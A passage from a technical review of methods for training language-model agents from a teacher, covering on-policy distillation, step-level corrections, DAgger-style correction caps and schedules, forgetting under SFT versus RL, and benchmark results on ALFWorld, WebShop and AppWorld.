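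Scoring every token makes OPD efficient. Thinking Machines cites figures from the Qwen team in which reinforcement learning raised a model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 55.0% to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU hours, while OPD raised it to 74.4% in 1,800. Thinking Machines' own replication started with a model that had already trained on 400,000 examples and used OPD to raise its score from 60% to 70%. It estimates that reaching 70% with more supervised training would have taken 9 to 30 times as much compute.

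The developers of Qwen3, MiMo and GLM-5 all use OPD after pre-training. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* finds that for OPD to work, the student and teacher need compatible ways of thinking, and the teacher must be able to do something the student hasn't already seen in training.

In an example from Thinking Machines, the student is asked how many ice cubes remain in a hot frying pan, treats the question as arithmetic, and gets it wrong. The teacher, which can solve the problem, gives low scores to the tokens that begin the wrong line of reasoning, but not to the wrong answer, which follows predictably from that reasoning. The low scores correctly fall where the error started. But the teacher may also fail to penalize tokens that continue a mistake already in the history, when the student needs to learn how to abandon it.

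Tool use makes this harder, because a wrong call puts misleading results into the history. In *SOD*, Zhong, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that after wrong tool calls, the gap between student and teacher grew sharply and the teacher's own predictions became less certain. They therefore give the teacher's signal less weight at steps where the gap is larger. If $d_k$ is the average gap between the two models' log-probabilities at step $k$, the weight on that step is roughly $d_1/d_k$, up to a cap, so a step with four times the first step's gap gets a quarter of the weight.

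A 1.7-billion-parameter student averaged 17.1 on mathematics, science and coding problems before training, 25.9 after SFT, 36.3 after OPD and 43.0 after SOD. SOD's loss also rewards correct final answers, so the weighting may not account for all of its lead. The weighting also weakens one argument for letting mistakes stand, because it reduces the teacher's influence at the histories that the student's mistakes create.

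### Writing a correction without running it

In OPD, the student never gets a complete alternative. The teacher can give "billing.py" a low score, but it then scores the next token as a continuation of "billing.py". In *Step-Level On-Policy Distillation* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the teacher writes a whole step instead. The student first finishes its rollout alone, and the program saves the history before every turn. For each saved history, the teacher writes the reasoning and action it would have produced. The teacher's input includes the student's earlier steps but none of the teacher's own corrections, and the program never runs anything the teacher writes.

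The student then trains on the teacher's steps. If $\tilde s_k$ is the teacher's step at history $h_k$ and a batch contains $K$ of them, the loss is

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{1}{|\tilde s_k|}\sum_j-\log\hat\pi(\tilde s_{k,j}\mid h_k,\tilde s_{k,<j}).$$

The inner sum averages over the tokens of one step, so a short command counts as much as a long explanation. The method would be a sampled version of OPD with forward KL if a step were a single token, and ordinary SFT if a step were the whole response. Used with an agent, it is close to DAgger with $\beta=0$, except that it trains on recent rollouts instead of a growing dataset.

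In the calendar example, the teacher's target on turn 2 is a search for the date function. On turn 3, billing.py is already open, so the target is whatever the teacher would do from there. This gives the student a target for recovering from its mistake. But the student never sees the search results, so Wang and colleagues' objection to OPD still applies. The rollout doesn't show what a better action would have led to.

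Like the DAgger-style mixture, the method needs only the teacher's text. The teacher can also write all its steps in parallel, because no step depends on another or has to wait for the environment.

Sun and colleagues tested it on ALFWorld's household tasks, with a 3-billion-parameter student and a 7-billion-parameter teacher that had learned the tasks through reinforcement learning. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed:

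| Model or training | Familiar rooms | Unfamiliar rooms | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student, untrained | 7.9 | 2.2 | 0.8 |
| SFT | 32.1 | 25.4 | 5.0 |
| OPD | 65.7 | 60.5 | 10.7 |
| TCOD (F2B) | 81.4 | 79.2 | 9.9 |
| Step-level OPD | 84.3 | 82.1 | 10.7 |
| Teacher | 85.7 | 76.9 | 6.6 |

The reported gain of 13.4 points over OPD is the average of gains of 18.6, 21.6 and 0. It depends heavily on the OPD baseline, which Sun and colleagues took from the TCOD paper, along with every other result except their own. In *UOPD*, a student of the same size trained with plain OPD scored above 85% in both kinds of room, higher than step-level OPD did here. The setups differ, so this doesn't show that OPD is better, but a well-tuned OPD run might close most of the gap. Step-level OPD solved about four more tasks in each kind of room than TCOD's F2B variant, which also lets the student take every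 turn.

On competition mathematics, step-level OPD averaged 57.7%, compared with 47.7% for OPD and 46.0% for the teacher. The student beat its teacher by almost 12 points, so it probably gained something besides the teacher's knowledge. The teacher always chose its most likely next token when producing targets, but all the models sampled at random in the test. Part of the gain may therefore come from the student learning to write less randomly.

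### Which way to pull the student

Thinking Machines' OPD uses reverse KL, while step-level OPD copies the teacher's text and so uses a form of forward KL. *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad, 2026) proves that a small training step along reverse KL can make a student worse, even when the teacher is better on average. The paper's method, DistIL, uses forward cross-entropy at the student's own states, which is forward KL plus a term that the student can't change.

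Their counterexample has three actions, with rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0. The numbers below illustrate it with a training step of size 0.1 under each measure:

| Action | Reward | Student | Teacher | After reverse KL step | After forward KL step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 1 | 10% | 60% | 14.5% | 15.0% |
| Mediocre | 0.5 | 60% | 1% | 48.2% | 54.1% |
| Bad | 0 | 30% | 39% | 37.3% | 30.9% |
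| Expected reward | | 0.400 | 0.605 | 0.386 | 0.421 |

A forward KL step moves each probability a tenth of the way to the teacher's. A reverse KL step depends on the ratio between the two models' probabilities. The student takes the mediocre action 60 times as often as the teacher, so the reverse KL step cuts that action sharply, and most of the freed probability goes to the bad action. If the student can represent the teacher exactly, continued training on reverse KL still brings it to match the teacher. The problem matters when training stops early or the student is too small to copy the teacher.

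DistIL also adds the average disagreement with the teacher at later tokens to each token's penalty. Ordinary OPD penalizes the choice of "billing.py" for being unlikely under the teacher, but not for the problems it causes ten turns later. Agrawal and colleagues construct a two-step problem where training reaches an expected reward of 1/3 without the added term and 2/5 with it. Thinking Machines tried counting later tokens and saw no improvement in practice.

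Agrawal and colleagues used a copy of the student as the teacher and gave it extra information, such as error messages or a correct solution. An 8-billion-parameter model averaged 76.1% on science questions with DistIL and 73.0% with a similar method based on reverse KL. On coding problems, the scores were 48.2% and 46.7%. These tasks take a single response, so the results are weak evidence about agents. For agents, the evidence is mixed. In Guided-OPD's tests, using reverse KL on every turn did slightly better than using forward KL on every turn.

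### Learning only from the student's own steps

Some researchers go further and argue that the student shouldn't copy another model's text at all. It can instead learn from its own successes through rejection sampling or RL. RL usually also makes its failed attempts less likely. Their main evidence is that imitation can erase abilities the student already has.

Suppose a model solves a type of problem by method A 30% of the time and by method B 10% of the time, and otherwise fails. Training it to reproduce only its successes would lead it to use A 75% of the time and B 25%, the same 3:1 ratio as before. Training it on an expert who always uses B would also make it succeed every time, but would remove method A. The KL divergence from the original model is $\ln(1/0.4)=0.92$ in the first case and $\ln(1/0.1)=2.30$ in the second. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) proves that, of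 all the ways to succeed every time, the one that keeps the model's successful methods in their original proportions gives the smallest divergence.

The study trained a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics, science questions or tool use, using SFT or RL with many settings for each, and then tested it on six unrelated benchmarks. At the same score on the new task, the RL models kept nearly all their earlier abilities, while the SFT models lost much more, especially after training on mathematics. A model's divergence from the original on the new task predicted how much it forgot. This divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-classification experiment and 71% in the language models.

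Shenfeld and colleagues also tested which part of RL limits forgetting. A model trained only on its own correct answers, which amounts to rejection sampling with new samples at every step, forgot roughly as little as one trained with full RL. A model trained on other models' good and bad answers forgot roughly as much as one trained with SFT. The reduction in forgetting therefore came from training on the model's own answers, and learning from failures wasn't necessary.

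Yet training on text the student didn't write can also cause little forgetting. In the image experiment, SFT on labels chosen to stay as close as possible to the original model caused even less forgetting than RL, and SFT on answers from an RL-trained model did as well as RL. Expert corrections that resemble what the student might have written could therefore cause little forgetting too.

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) report the size of the losses for SFT on answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and for the RL method GRPO. The table shows the gain on the new task and the average loss on other tasks, in percentage points. A negative loss is an improvement.

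| Student and new task | SFT: gain | SFT: loss | GRPO: gain | GRPO: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 8B, general knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 8B, arithmetic | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, following instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, general knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, arithmetic | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

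Student models that trained on their own correct answers also forgot a great deal if they generated all the answers before training began, but they forgot little if they generated new ones at the start of each pass through the data. Similarly, when Thinking Machines fine-tuned a model on its own samples, the model got worse at following instructions at every practical learning rate. Rejection sampling from a fixed set of old rollouts therefore protects against forgetting much less than RL does.

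### How far the evidence on forgetting goes

Other work questions whether SFT has to cause this much forgetting. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) argues that SFT causes much less forgetting than researchers commonly report, and that pushing for the highest score on the new task causes severe forgetting with both SFT and an on-policy self-distillation method. Chen, Razin and colleagues had found that a lower learning rate reduced forgetting with SFT, but the student then didn't reach the same score on the new task. They also found that divergence from the original model didn't always predict forgetting, contrary to Shenfeld and colleagues' result.

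*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) describes a similar trade-off in a 3-billion-parameter model, where SFT learned a science task faster but damaged more of the internal circuits behind the model's earlier abilities.

Results from robot experiments are also mixed. In *VLA-OPD* (2026), SFT on recorded demonstrations reduced success on some tasks outside the training set to close to zero, while RL and on-policy distillation largely avoided this. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) finds that on-policy RL also needed a large pretrained model and LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model.

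Agents can also forget during RL. *Agentic-OPD* (2026) saved 100 versions of a search agent over one training run and found that even the best version solved fewer tasks than the 100 versions had solved collectively. Some of that gap must be luck, because the collective total includes any task that even one version happened to get right. The gap also appeared in the study's four other kinds of task.

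OPD can sometimes restore a lost ability. Thinking Machines trained a model on company documents, and its score for following instructions fell from 85% to 45%. Mixing ordinary chat examples into the training data kept the score at 79%. OPD with the original model as teacher then raised it to 83%, and the model's knowledge of the documents rose from 36% to 41%.

This evidence supports RL and OPD more clearly than it supports step-level OPD. RL and OPD adjust the probabilities of tokens the student wrote. Step-level OPD starts from the student's histories, but its targets are another model's text, as in SFT. The comparisons of SFT with RL change both the text and the method, so they can't show whether using the student's histories is enough to prevent forgetting.

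### When the student never gets far enough

Supporters of correction reply that a weak student's own rollouts cover too little of the task. This affects RL most, because it needs some attempts to succeed. Agrawal and colleagues collected 738 mathematics problems that a 4-billion-parameter model had failed in all of 512 attempts. GRPO had no successes to learn from and left the model's test scores unchanged. DistIL, whose teacher could see the solutions, improved the scores.

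OPD and step-level OPD can learn from failed rollouts, but they train only on the histories those rollouts reach. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledged this limit from the start. They assumed the student could already write adequate answers, and they fine-tuned their students before using OPD.

The *JudgeMix* results from Hsieh and colleagues show the problem. On AppWorld's familiar tasks, step-level labels on the untrained student's own rollouts did about as well as expert demonstrations for the 9-billion-parameter student, at 77.8%. They gave the 2-billion-parameter student only 17.2%, about half of what demonstrations did. The rollouts the students learned from help explain the difference:

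| Source of AppWorld rollouts | Rollouts that succeeded | Average number of turns |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 89.7% | 15.0 |
| 9B student | 32.8% | 18.4 |
| 2B student | 0.0% | 31.6 |

The smaller student's rollouts were twice as long as the expert's, but none of the 720 completed its task. Although the expert had supplied a good action at every turn, the dataset contained few examples of how to finish a task. Rejection sampling was impossible for this student, and for the larger one it worked far less well than the methods that used the expert's actions.

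Task difficulty matters as much as the student's size. On AutomationBench's office tasks, only 4% of the 9-billion-parameter student's own rollouts succeeded, and step-level labels did worse than both demonstrations and DAgger.

However, Hsieh and colleagues collected each dataset once, from the untrained student. This puts step-level labels at a disadvantage, because in normal use the student's rollouts improve as it learns. Sun and colleagues' student started at 7.9% on ALFWorld's familiar rooms and reached 84.3% by training on its own recent rollouts. New rollouts aren't always enough for a weak student, though. OPD uses them too, and the smallest students still scored close to zero on ScienceWorld.

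A developer could also train the student on demonstrations first and then let it act alone. After training only on demonstrations, the 2-billion-parameter student would finish its task in about a third of AppWorld rollouts, similar to the 9-billion-parameter student before training. Step-level labels might work much better from that starting point, but Hsieh and colleagues didn't test this.

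## How many corrections to allow

A developer who wants to correct some of a student's mistakes but not all of them has to limit the corrections. Researchers use four kinds of limit, which behave differently as the student improves:

| Limit | What the developer sets | What happens as the student improves |
|---|---|---|
| Cap per rollout | The number of corrections after which the next mistake ends the rollout | The expert acts less, because there are fewer mistakes |
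| Target share of turns | The fraction of turns on which the expert acts | The expert acts as often as before |
| Decaying schedule | A share of turns that falls during training, sometimes to zero | The expert acts less, at a pace fixed in advance |
| Budget of human attention | How often the program may interrupt a person | The interruptions continue at the same rate unless the developer lowers the budget |

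UI-S1 uses a patch threshold to cap the number of corrections. UOPD and Guided-OPD instead set a target share of corrections and lower it on a schedule. The idea of budgeting human attention comes from robotics.

### What a cap does to coverage

When a rollout follows a recording, the cap determines how much of the recording the student practises. The earlier formula for one patch extends to a cap of $\epsilon$ patches. The student reaches turn $t$ if it made at most $\epsilon$ mismatches on the $t-1$ turns before it. With $p$ again the chance of matching each recorded action, independently of the others, the probability is

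$$\sum_{k=0}^{\epsilon}\binom{t-1}{k}\,p^{\,t-1-k}(1-p)^k.$$

For a ten-step task and a student that matches 70% of the time, this gives:

| | No patches | One | Two | No cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts that reach the last step | 4% | 20% | 46% | 100% |
| Average number of turns attempted | 3.2 | 6.1 | 8.1 | 10 |

The first patch adds 2.8 turns of practice to the average rollout, and the second adds 2.1. Removing the cap adds only another 1.9 turns, because few rollouts need many more patches.

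The effect of a cap depends on the student and the length of the task. With the recorded history in its input, UI-S1's base model matched 56% of recorded actions after SFT, and the finished UI-S1 matched 68%. A student that matches 56% of actions reaches the last step of a ten-step task in only 4% of rollouts with one patch and 16% with two. A student that matches 90% does so in 77% and 95% of rollouts. On a five-step task, even a student that matches 70% reaches the last step 92% of the time with two patches, so a higher cap would change little.

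Real mismatches are unlikely to be independent. An unfamiliar app may cause several in a row, while a simple task may cause none. Some rollouts would then need no patches, and others would need more than the formula predicts.

### UI-S1's results with different caps

Lu and colleagues trained UI-S1 with zero, one, two and unlimited patches, at three data sizes and with three ways of filling in the reasoning behind a patched action. The table shows the percentage of AndroidWorld tasks completed:

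| Reasoning behind the patch | Training samples | No patches | One | Two | No cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 21.0 | 24.0 | 25.4 | 25.6 |
| None | 500 | 27.2 | 29.1 | 31.5 | 30.8 |
| None | 1,000 | 30.0 | 34.0 | 33.9 | 34.5 |
| Written by another model | 200 | 21.0 | 19.7 | 25.0 | 24.0 |
| Written by another model | 500 | 27.2 | 25.0 | 26.0 | 24.0 |
| Written by another model | 1,000 | 30.0 | 24.6 | 25.3 | 24.0 |
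| Written by the student, given the answer | 200 | 21.0 | 25.0 | 24.9 | 26.9 |
| Written by the student, given the answer | 500 | 27.2 | 28.2 | 29.8 | 31.5 |
| Written by the student, given the answer | 1,000 | 30.0 | 31.4 | 31.9 | 32.8 |

The AndroidWorld scores don't support the paper's conclusion that a higher cap consistently improves results on both AndroidWorld and the recorded test that stops at the first mismatch. Nine of the 27 increases in the cap shown in the table lowered the score. Three of those nine drops are in the rows without another model's reasoning, and each of the three amounts to less than one task.

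The other six are in the rows with another model's reasoning. With 1,000 samples, removing the cap lowered the score from 30.0 to 24.0, a difference of seven tasks. Without the cap, the score was 24.0 at all three data sizes, so using five times as much data didn't help.

The same students compared differently on the recorded test. At 1,000 samples, the student trained without a cap got further through the average recorded task than the student trained without patches (31.8% against 29.6%), but completed fewer tasks in full (13.3% against 15.0%). Lu and colleagues average these two measures into an overall score, which was slightly higher for the student trained without a cap (22.6 against 22.3). A developer who relied on that score would have chosen this student, even though it did six points worse on live tasks.

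For patches without reasoning, the first patch helps most. Averaged over the three data sizes, it added 3.0 points on AndroidWorld, the second added 1.2, and removing the cap added almost nothing. A separate set of runs showed the same pattern, with scores of 25.6, 28.0, 28.9 and 28.4 as the cap rose. The live score levels off sooner than coverage does in the calculation above. One possible reason is that many of the recordings are short. Another is that turns after several patches are less useful for training, because the history contains several actions the student didn't choose.

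Lu and colleagues chose a limit of one patch because it scored 34.0 while keeping computation low. Training without a cap scored 34.5, a difference of less than one task. In the ten-step example, a student trained without a cap generates about 65% more turns than one allowed a single patch, and generating turns and learning from them takes most of the computation in such training.

They also report that higher caps kept the student's policy entropy higher during training. Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its choices. It is zero if the model always picks the same option and 0.69 if it picks evenly between two. Some variety is necessary because this kind of RL compares several attempts at the same recording, and the student learns nothing if they all earn the same reward.

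Lu and colleagues take the higher entropy as a sign of more diverse exploration, which keeps the student from converging too early. Entropy could also rise because a higher cap adds late turns to the rollouts. If the student's entropy is higher on those turns, the average rises even if its behaviour on earlier turns is unchanged. Either way, the extra entropy brought no clear gain on live tasks beyond the second patch.

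### Budgeting a person's attention

A patch takes no one's time, but a person who corrects an agent has to stop doing something else. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, define the burden on someone who supervises a robot as

$$B = C\,(L+I).$$

$C$ is the average number of times per attempt that the robot hands over control, $I$ is the average number of actions the person then takes, and $L$ is the time lost in switching, measured in actions. When switching is slow, the number of interruptions matters more than their length. For example, if a switch takes as long as 20 actions, four interventions of 5 actions each impose a burden of 100, while one intervention of 40 actions imposes a burden of 60.

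ThriftyDAgger therefore limits interruptions. It works as follows:

1. Train several copies of the robot's policy on different samples of the person's data. A state is novel if the copies disagree about what to do, as in EnsembleDAgger.
2. Train another network to estimate the robot's chance of completing the task from each state. The risk is one minus this estimate.
3. Choose a target rate, such as 1%. Set the novelty threshold so that 1% of the states the robot has visited exceed it, and set the risk threshold in the same way.
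4. Give the person control when either threshold is exceeded.
5. Return control only when the robot's proposed action is close to the person's and the risk is below its median.
6. After each attempt, retrain the robot on the person's actions.

The risk estimate identifies situations that are familiar but where a small mistake can cause failure, such as lowering a ring over a peg. The strict condition for returning control makes interventions longer and less frequent.

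Hoque and colleagues tested the method on that ring-and-peg task in simulation, with a target rate of 1%. They compared it with HG-DAgger, where the person decides when to take over, and with two methods that predict when the robot's action would differ from the person's. SafeDAgger switches whenever the predicted difference is large, and LazyDAgger adds a stricter rule for switching back. The handovers and actions below are averages per successful training attempt, and the last column shows how often the trained robot succeeded alone:

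| Method | Handovers | Person's actions | Success alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | None | None | 24% |
| SafeDAgger | 3.89 | 19.8 | 24% |
| LazyDAgger | 1.46 | 13.2 | 48% |
| HG-DAgger | 1.49 | 20.3 | 57% |
| ThriftyDAgger without novelty | 0.79 | 35.1 | 49% |
| ThriftyDAgger without risk | 0.99 | 7.8 | 49% |
| ThriftyDAgger | 0.88 | 43.6 | 73% |

The 1% target applies to the rate of handovers, not to the person's share of the work. The person took 43.6 actions per attempt and the robot took 60.0, so the person took 42% of the total. Handovers also exceeded the target, occurring on 1.9% of steps, because the novelty and risk thresholds each allow about 1% separately. Novelty caused handovers on 1.15% of steps and risk on 0.79%.

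ThriftyDAgger's students thus learned from more than twice as many of the person's actions as HG-DAgger's, which may explain part of their higher success rate. The extra actions don't explain all of it, because the version without the novelty test collected 35.1 actions per attempt and succeeded only 49% of the time.

By the burden formula, ThriftyDAgger is less work for the person than SafeDAgger if a switch is more work than about 8 actions, but it is less work than LazyDAgger only if a switch is more work than about 52 actions.

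In a study with ten participants, switching seemed to hurt performance. Each participant supervised three simulated robots while playing a card-matching memory game. With ThriftyDAgger, the robots interrupted participants 7.9 times on average and completed 9.2 tasks, and participants found 33.0 pairs of cards. With LazyDAgger, the robots interrupted them 10.0 times and completed 5.1 tasks, and participants found 20.9 pairs. SafeDAgger caused 22.1 interruptions and led to worse results on both the robot tasks and the game.

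These experiments show that a developer can set a budget and roughly keep to it, but not what the budget should be. Hoque and colleagues used 1% throughout and left the effect of other rates to future work. They suggest that the rate could vary over time, for example by being higher in training than in deployment.

### A threshold that follows the student

UOPD sets its threshold in a similar way for language-model agents. Its uncertainty score is minus the average log-probability per token that the teacher gives the student's response, so higher scores mean lower confidence. Suppose the ten most recent scores, in order, are

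0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.9, 1.1, 1.4 and 2.0.

With a target rate of 30%, the threshold is 0.9, because three of the ten scores are above it. With a target rate of 10%, the threshold is 1.4. If the student's next proposal scores 1.2, the teacher replaces it under the 30% target but not the 10% target. The program recalculates the threshold from recent scores at the start of each rollout.

The threshold is relative, so the teacher keeps making corrections no matter how much the student improves. If training halved all ten scores, the threshold for a 30% target would fall to 0.45. The teacher would then replace a proposal that scored 0.55, which it would have accepted before. A developer who wants fewer corrections as the student improves has to lower the target rate.

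The actual rate can also differ from the target. In an ALFWorld run where the target fell to 5%, the teacher took about 4% of all turns over the last 20 batches. Its average share per rollout was only about 2%, because corrections were concentrated in long rollouts. About 78% of rollouts received no correction.

*UOPD* compares three schedules for the 3-billion-parameter student. The first row shows plain OPD for comparison:

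| Teacher's target share of turns | ALFWorld, familiar rooms | ALFWorld, unfamiliar rooms | WebShop score | WebShop success | WebShop turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (OPD) | 88.1 | 85.3 | 77.5 | 66.9 | 7.4 |
| 30% falling to 5% | 90.0 | 88.8 | 82.4 | 69.3 | 6.5 |
| Constant 15% | 90.0 | 89.6 | 78.0 | 67.7 | 7.0 |
| 50% falling to 30% | 90.5 | 86.6 | 69.9 | 59.4 | 8.2 |

The schedule made little difference on ALFWorld. The three scores for familiar rooms differ by at most one task, and those for unfamiliar rooms differ by at most four.

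On WebShop, the heaviest schedule did worse than OPD, which uses no corrections. It scored 69.9, 7.6 points lower, and succeeded on about ten fewer of the 128 tasks. The constant 15% schedule was barely better than OPD, and only the schedule that fell to 5% clearly helped.

The three schedules differ in the total number of corrections, the correction rate at the end of training, and whether the rate falls at all. The WebShop results get worse as the total and the final rate rise together, so they can't show which of the two matters.

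The best amount probably depends on the student as well. For the 1.5-billion-parameter student, the standard schedule fell from 50% to 30%, and with it UOPD clearly beat OPD on WebShop. A weaker student may need more help, but the paper reports no other schedule for this student, so a lower rate might have worked even better. Oddly, the smaller student outscored the larger one under the same schedule, 76.8 to 69.9. A greater need for help wouldn't explain that, though chance differences between training runs may explain part of it.

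### Withdrawing the expert completely

Guided-OPD lowers the teacher's share from 100% to zero. Li, Zheng and colleagues compared this with fixed shares and with other curves, using the 1.7-billion-parameter student. The table shows the partial-credit score and the success rate, averaged as before:

| Teacher's share of turns | Score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (OPD) | 32.3 | 16.1% |
| Fixed at 25% | 34.4 | 16.1% |
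| Fixed at 50% | 35.2 | 15.6% |
| Fixed at 75% | 35.9 | 14.8% |
| Falling to zero, exponential curve | 34.4 | 15.8% |
| Falling to zero, straight line | 36.1 | 17.0% |
| Falling to zero, cosine curve | 37.9 | 19.9% |

When the teacher took a fixed share of turns, a larger share raised the partial-credit score but lowered the success rate. Li, Zheng and colleagues suggest that a student with constant help learns to reproduce the teacher's intermediate steps but gets too little practice at working alone. When another model supplied the reasoning, UI-S1's students also got further on recorded tasks with more patches but finished them less often.

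The benefit of withdrawal seems to come from when the teacher helps rather than from the total amount of help. The cosine curve averages 50% over the 200 steps it lasts, or 40% over the full 250 steps of training. Fixed shares of 25% and 50%, which lie on either side of that 40% average, both did worse than the cosine curve on both measures. Help early in training therefore appears to be worth more than the same amount spread evenly.

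The best shape for the curve is less certain. The straight line's success rate was 2.9 points lower than the cosine curve's, even though both give the teacher the same average share if the straight line also runs from 100% to zero over 200 steps. Li, Zheng and colleagues credit the cosine curve's slow start, which keeps help high while the student is weakest, and its smooth finish. They think the exponential curve withdraws help too early. But their configuration lists a single random seed, so the ranking might change with another set of runs.

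Guided-OPD tested only one starting rate and one duration, which it used for every student and benchmark, so its results can't show whether other settings would work better. A student that already completes some tasks might do better with a lower starting rate, as UOPD's 3-billion-parameter student did.

### Separating the number of corrections from their placement

The language-model experiments all show that more corrections are not always better. UI-S1 got most of its benefit from the first patch or two, UOPD's heaviest schedule harmed the larger student on WebShop, and no fixed share in Guided-OPD raised the success rate above OPD's.

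The papers don't agree that the expert must withdraw completely. UOPD's best schedules never reduced expert correction to zero, and a constant rate of 15% gave its highest score in unfamiliar rooms. The coding students of Li, Qiang and colleagues also beat OPD, although the teacher still took 60% of the turns at the end. These students trained on the teacher's response at every turn, which may make a high share of teacher turns less harmful.

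The experiments that varied the cap or the target rate changed both the number of corrections and their placement. A higher cap in UI-S1 adds patches on later turns and makes the rollouts longer. A higher target rate in UOPD lowers the threshold, so the extra corrections fall on turns where the teacher objected less to the student's action. These corrections probably help less, as a correction at a random turn helped less in the one-correction experiment on ALFWorld. The heavy schedule may therefore have failed because the teacher acted too often, or because most of its additional corrections were unnecessary.

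*UOPD*'s comparison with random turns varies placement at a single schedule, 30% falling to 5%. To separate the two explanations, a developer would have to repeat it at several rates. For example, one could train the same student on WebShop with the teacher taking 5%, 15%, 30% or 50% of turns throughout, and choose those turns in three ways:

- at random
- where the teacher's confidence is lowest
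- at random, but with the same distribution of turn numbers as the low-confidence corrections, to remove any advantage from acting early

The developer would have to match the actual correction rates, since these can drift from the target, and keep the training loss the same. Each combination would need several training runs, and the student would have to be tested working alone.

If too many corrections are harmful in themselves, students should perform worse at high correction rates no matter how the developer chooses which turns to correct. If unnecessary corrections only dilute the useful ones, correcting low-confidence turns should have a large advantage over correcting random turns at a 5% rate, and that advantage should shrink as the rate rises. Correcting random turns should give about the same result at every rate.

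## Which situations the agent trains on, and whether it learns to recover

Corrections also determine which situations appear in the training data. They add late turns and completed tasks but remove the aftermath of the student's mistakes.

### What corrections add to the data and what they remove

Hsieh and colleagues generated the same number of rollouts for every method they compared on a benchmark. The table shows the percentage that completed the task, before any filtering, and the average number of turns:

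| Who acts | AppWorld 2B: success | Turns | AppWorld 9B: success | Turns | AutomationBench 9B: success | Turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student alone | 0.0 | 31.6 | 32.8 | 18.4 | 4.0 | 36.8 |
| Expert on a random half of turns | 51.2 | 18.4 | 60.2 | 15.3 | 17.3 | 25.4 |
| Student, then expert from a random turn | 75.7 | 17.5 | 81.1 | 15.4 | 18.7 | 30.0 |
| Expert where the judge rejects | 78.5 | 14.7 | 72.1 | 15.3 | 22.3 | 26.6 |
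| Expert alone | 89.7 | 15.0 | 89.7 | 15.0 | 19.7 | 27.5 |

Judged corrections raised the 2-billion-parameter student's success rate from zero to 78.5% and cut the average length by more than half. They worked less well with the 9-billion-parameter student, perhaps because the judge rejected fewer of its actions, so the expert took fewer turns.

Rollouts that succeed more often don't always make better training data. The expert's own AppWorld rollouts succeeded most often, but the 2B student trained on them scored 32.1 on familiar tasks, lower than the students trained on any of the three kinds of mixed rollout.

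Success rates also don't show how often a history contains one of the student's mistakes. Suppose the student makes a mistake on 20% of its turns, the expert makes none, and a judge catches 90% of the student's mistakes. If mistakes are independent, the chance that the history at turn 15 contains at least one is $1-(1-q)^{14}$, where $q$ is the share of turns on which a mistake runs:

| Who acts | $q$ | Histories at turn 15 that contain a mistake |
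|---|---|---|
| Student alone | 20% | 96% |
| Expert on a random half of turns | 10% | 77% |
| Expert where the judge rejects | 2% | 25% |
| Expert alone | 0% | 0% |

A judge that catches more mistakes widens the gap between the histories the student sees in training and those it sees in use. If the judge caught 99% of mistakes, only 3% of the training histories at turn 15 would contain an uncorrected one. If every mistake were corrected in time, the student would have no examples from which to learn to recover.

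Hsieh and colleagues put some of these examples back. When the judge rejects an action, the program runs it anyway on a side branch and records the result. The expert then supplies the next action from there, and the student trains on it. The main rollout continues from before the mistake, with the expert's replacement. In the calendar example, the side branch opens the wrong file and the training target is the expert's way out of it, while the main rollout goes straight to the search. The table shows what these branches add on AppWorld:

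| Training | 2B, familiar apps | 2B, new apps | 9B, familiar apps | 9B, new apps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert demonstrations | 32.1 | 19.2 | 77.4 | 65.0 |
| Random mixing (DAgger) | 35.6 | 19.2 | 77.0 | 66.0 |
| JudgeMix without side branches | 33.4 | 18.3 | 77.5 | 68.2 |
| JudgeMix with side branches | 40.9 | 23.3 | 78.7 | 69.8 |

Without the branches, the 2B student did slightly worse than with random mixing. Adding the branches raised its score by 7.5 points on familiar apps (about 13 tasks) and 5 points on new ones (about 21 tasks). The 9B student gained only two tasks on familiar apps and seven on new ones, because it makes fewer mistakes and so benefits less from practice in fixing them.

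The branches also add training examples, so some of the gain may come from more data. The scores count completed tasks and don't directly measure how often the student recovers.

### Whose history, and whose words

*Beyond On-Policy vs. Off-Policy* (Gao, Zou and Marttinen, 2026) separates the source of the history from other differences between methods. A model writes an action one token at a time, so the words it has already written in the current action shape the rest. Either the teacher or the student can supply the history, and either can supply the beginning of the current action, which makes four combinations. In all four, the student learns to match the teacher's next-token probabilities.

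Suppose the student in the calendar example has opened the wrong file, so the history is the student's. If the action is the teacher's, the teacher writes the whole response from that point. If the action is also the student's, the student starts to write "edit billing.py", and the teacher gives its probabilities for each next word. This second case is ordinary on-policy distillation.

The teacher and student start as the same model, so differences in size or model family can't affect the results. The teacher stays fixed and also gets written guidance on each type of task, with strategies, tips on tools and common failures. For each combination, Gao and colleagues trained one student from each of three models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, in four environments. These were ToolQA, whose questions require looking up data; OfficeBench, which involves email, calendars and documents; ALFWorld;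 and WebShop. Training ran for eight rounds, and after each round the current student generated new data.

The table shows the percentage of tasks completed, averaged here over the three models:

| History | Current action | ToolQA | OfficeBench | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained student | | 17.5 | 7.8 | 39.3 | 8.5 |
| Teacher's | Teacher's | 83.0 | 73.1 | 70.9 | 72.8 |
| Student's | Teacher's | 82.7 | 76.1 | 73.5 | 76.1 |
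| Teacher's | Student's | 81.7 | 73.4 | 71.1 | 72.3 |
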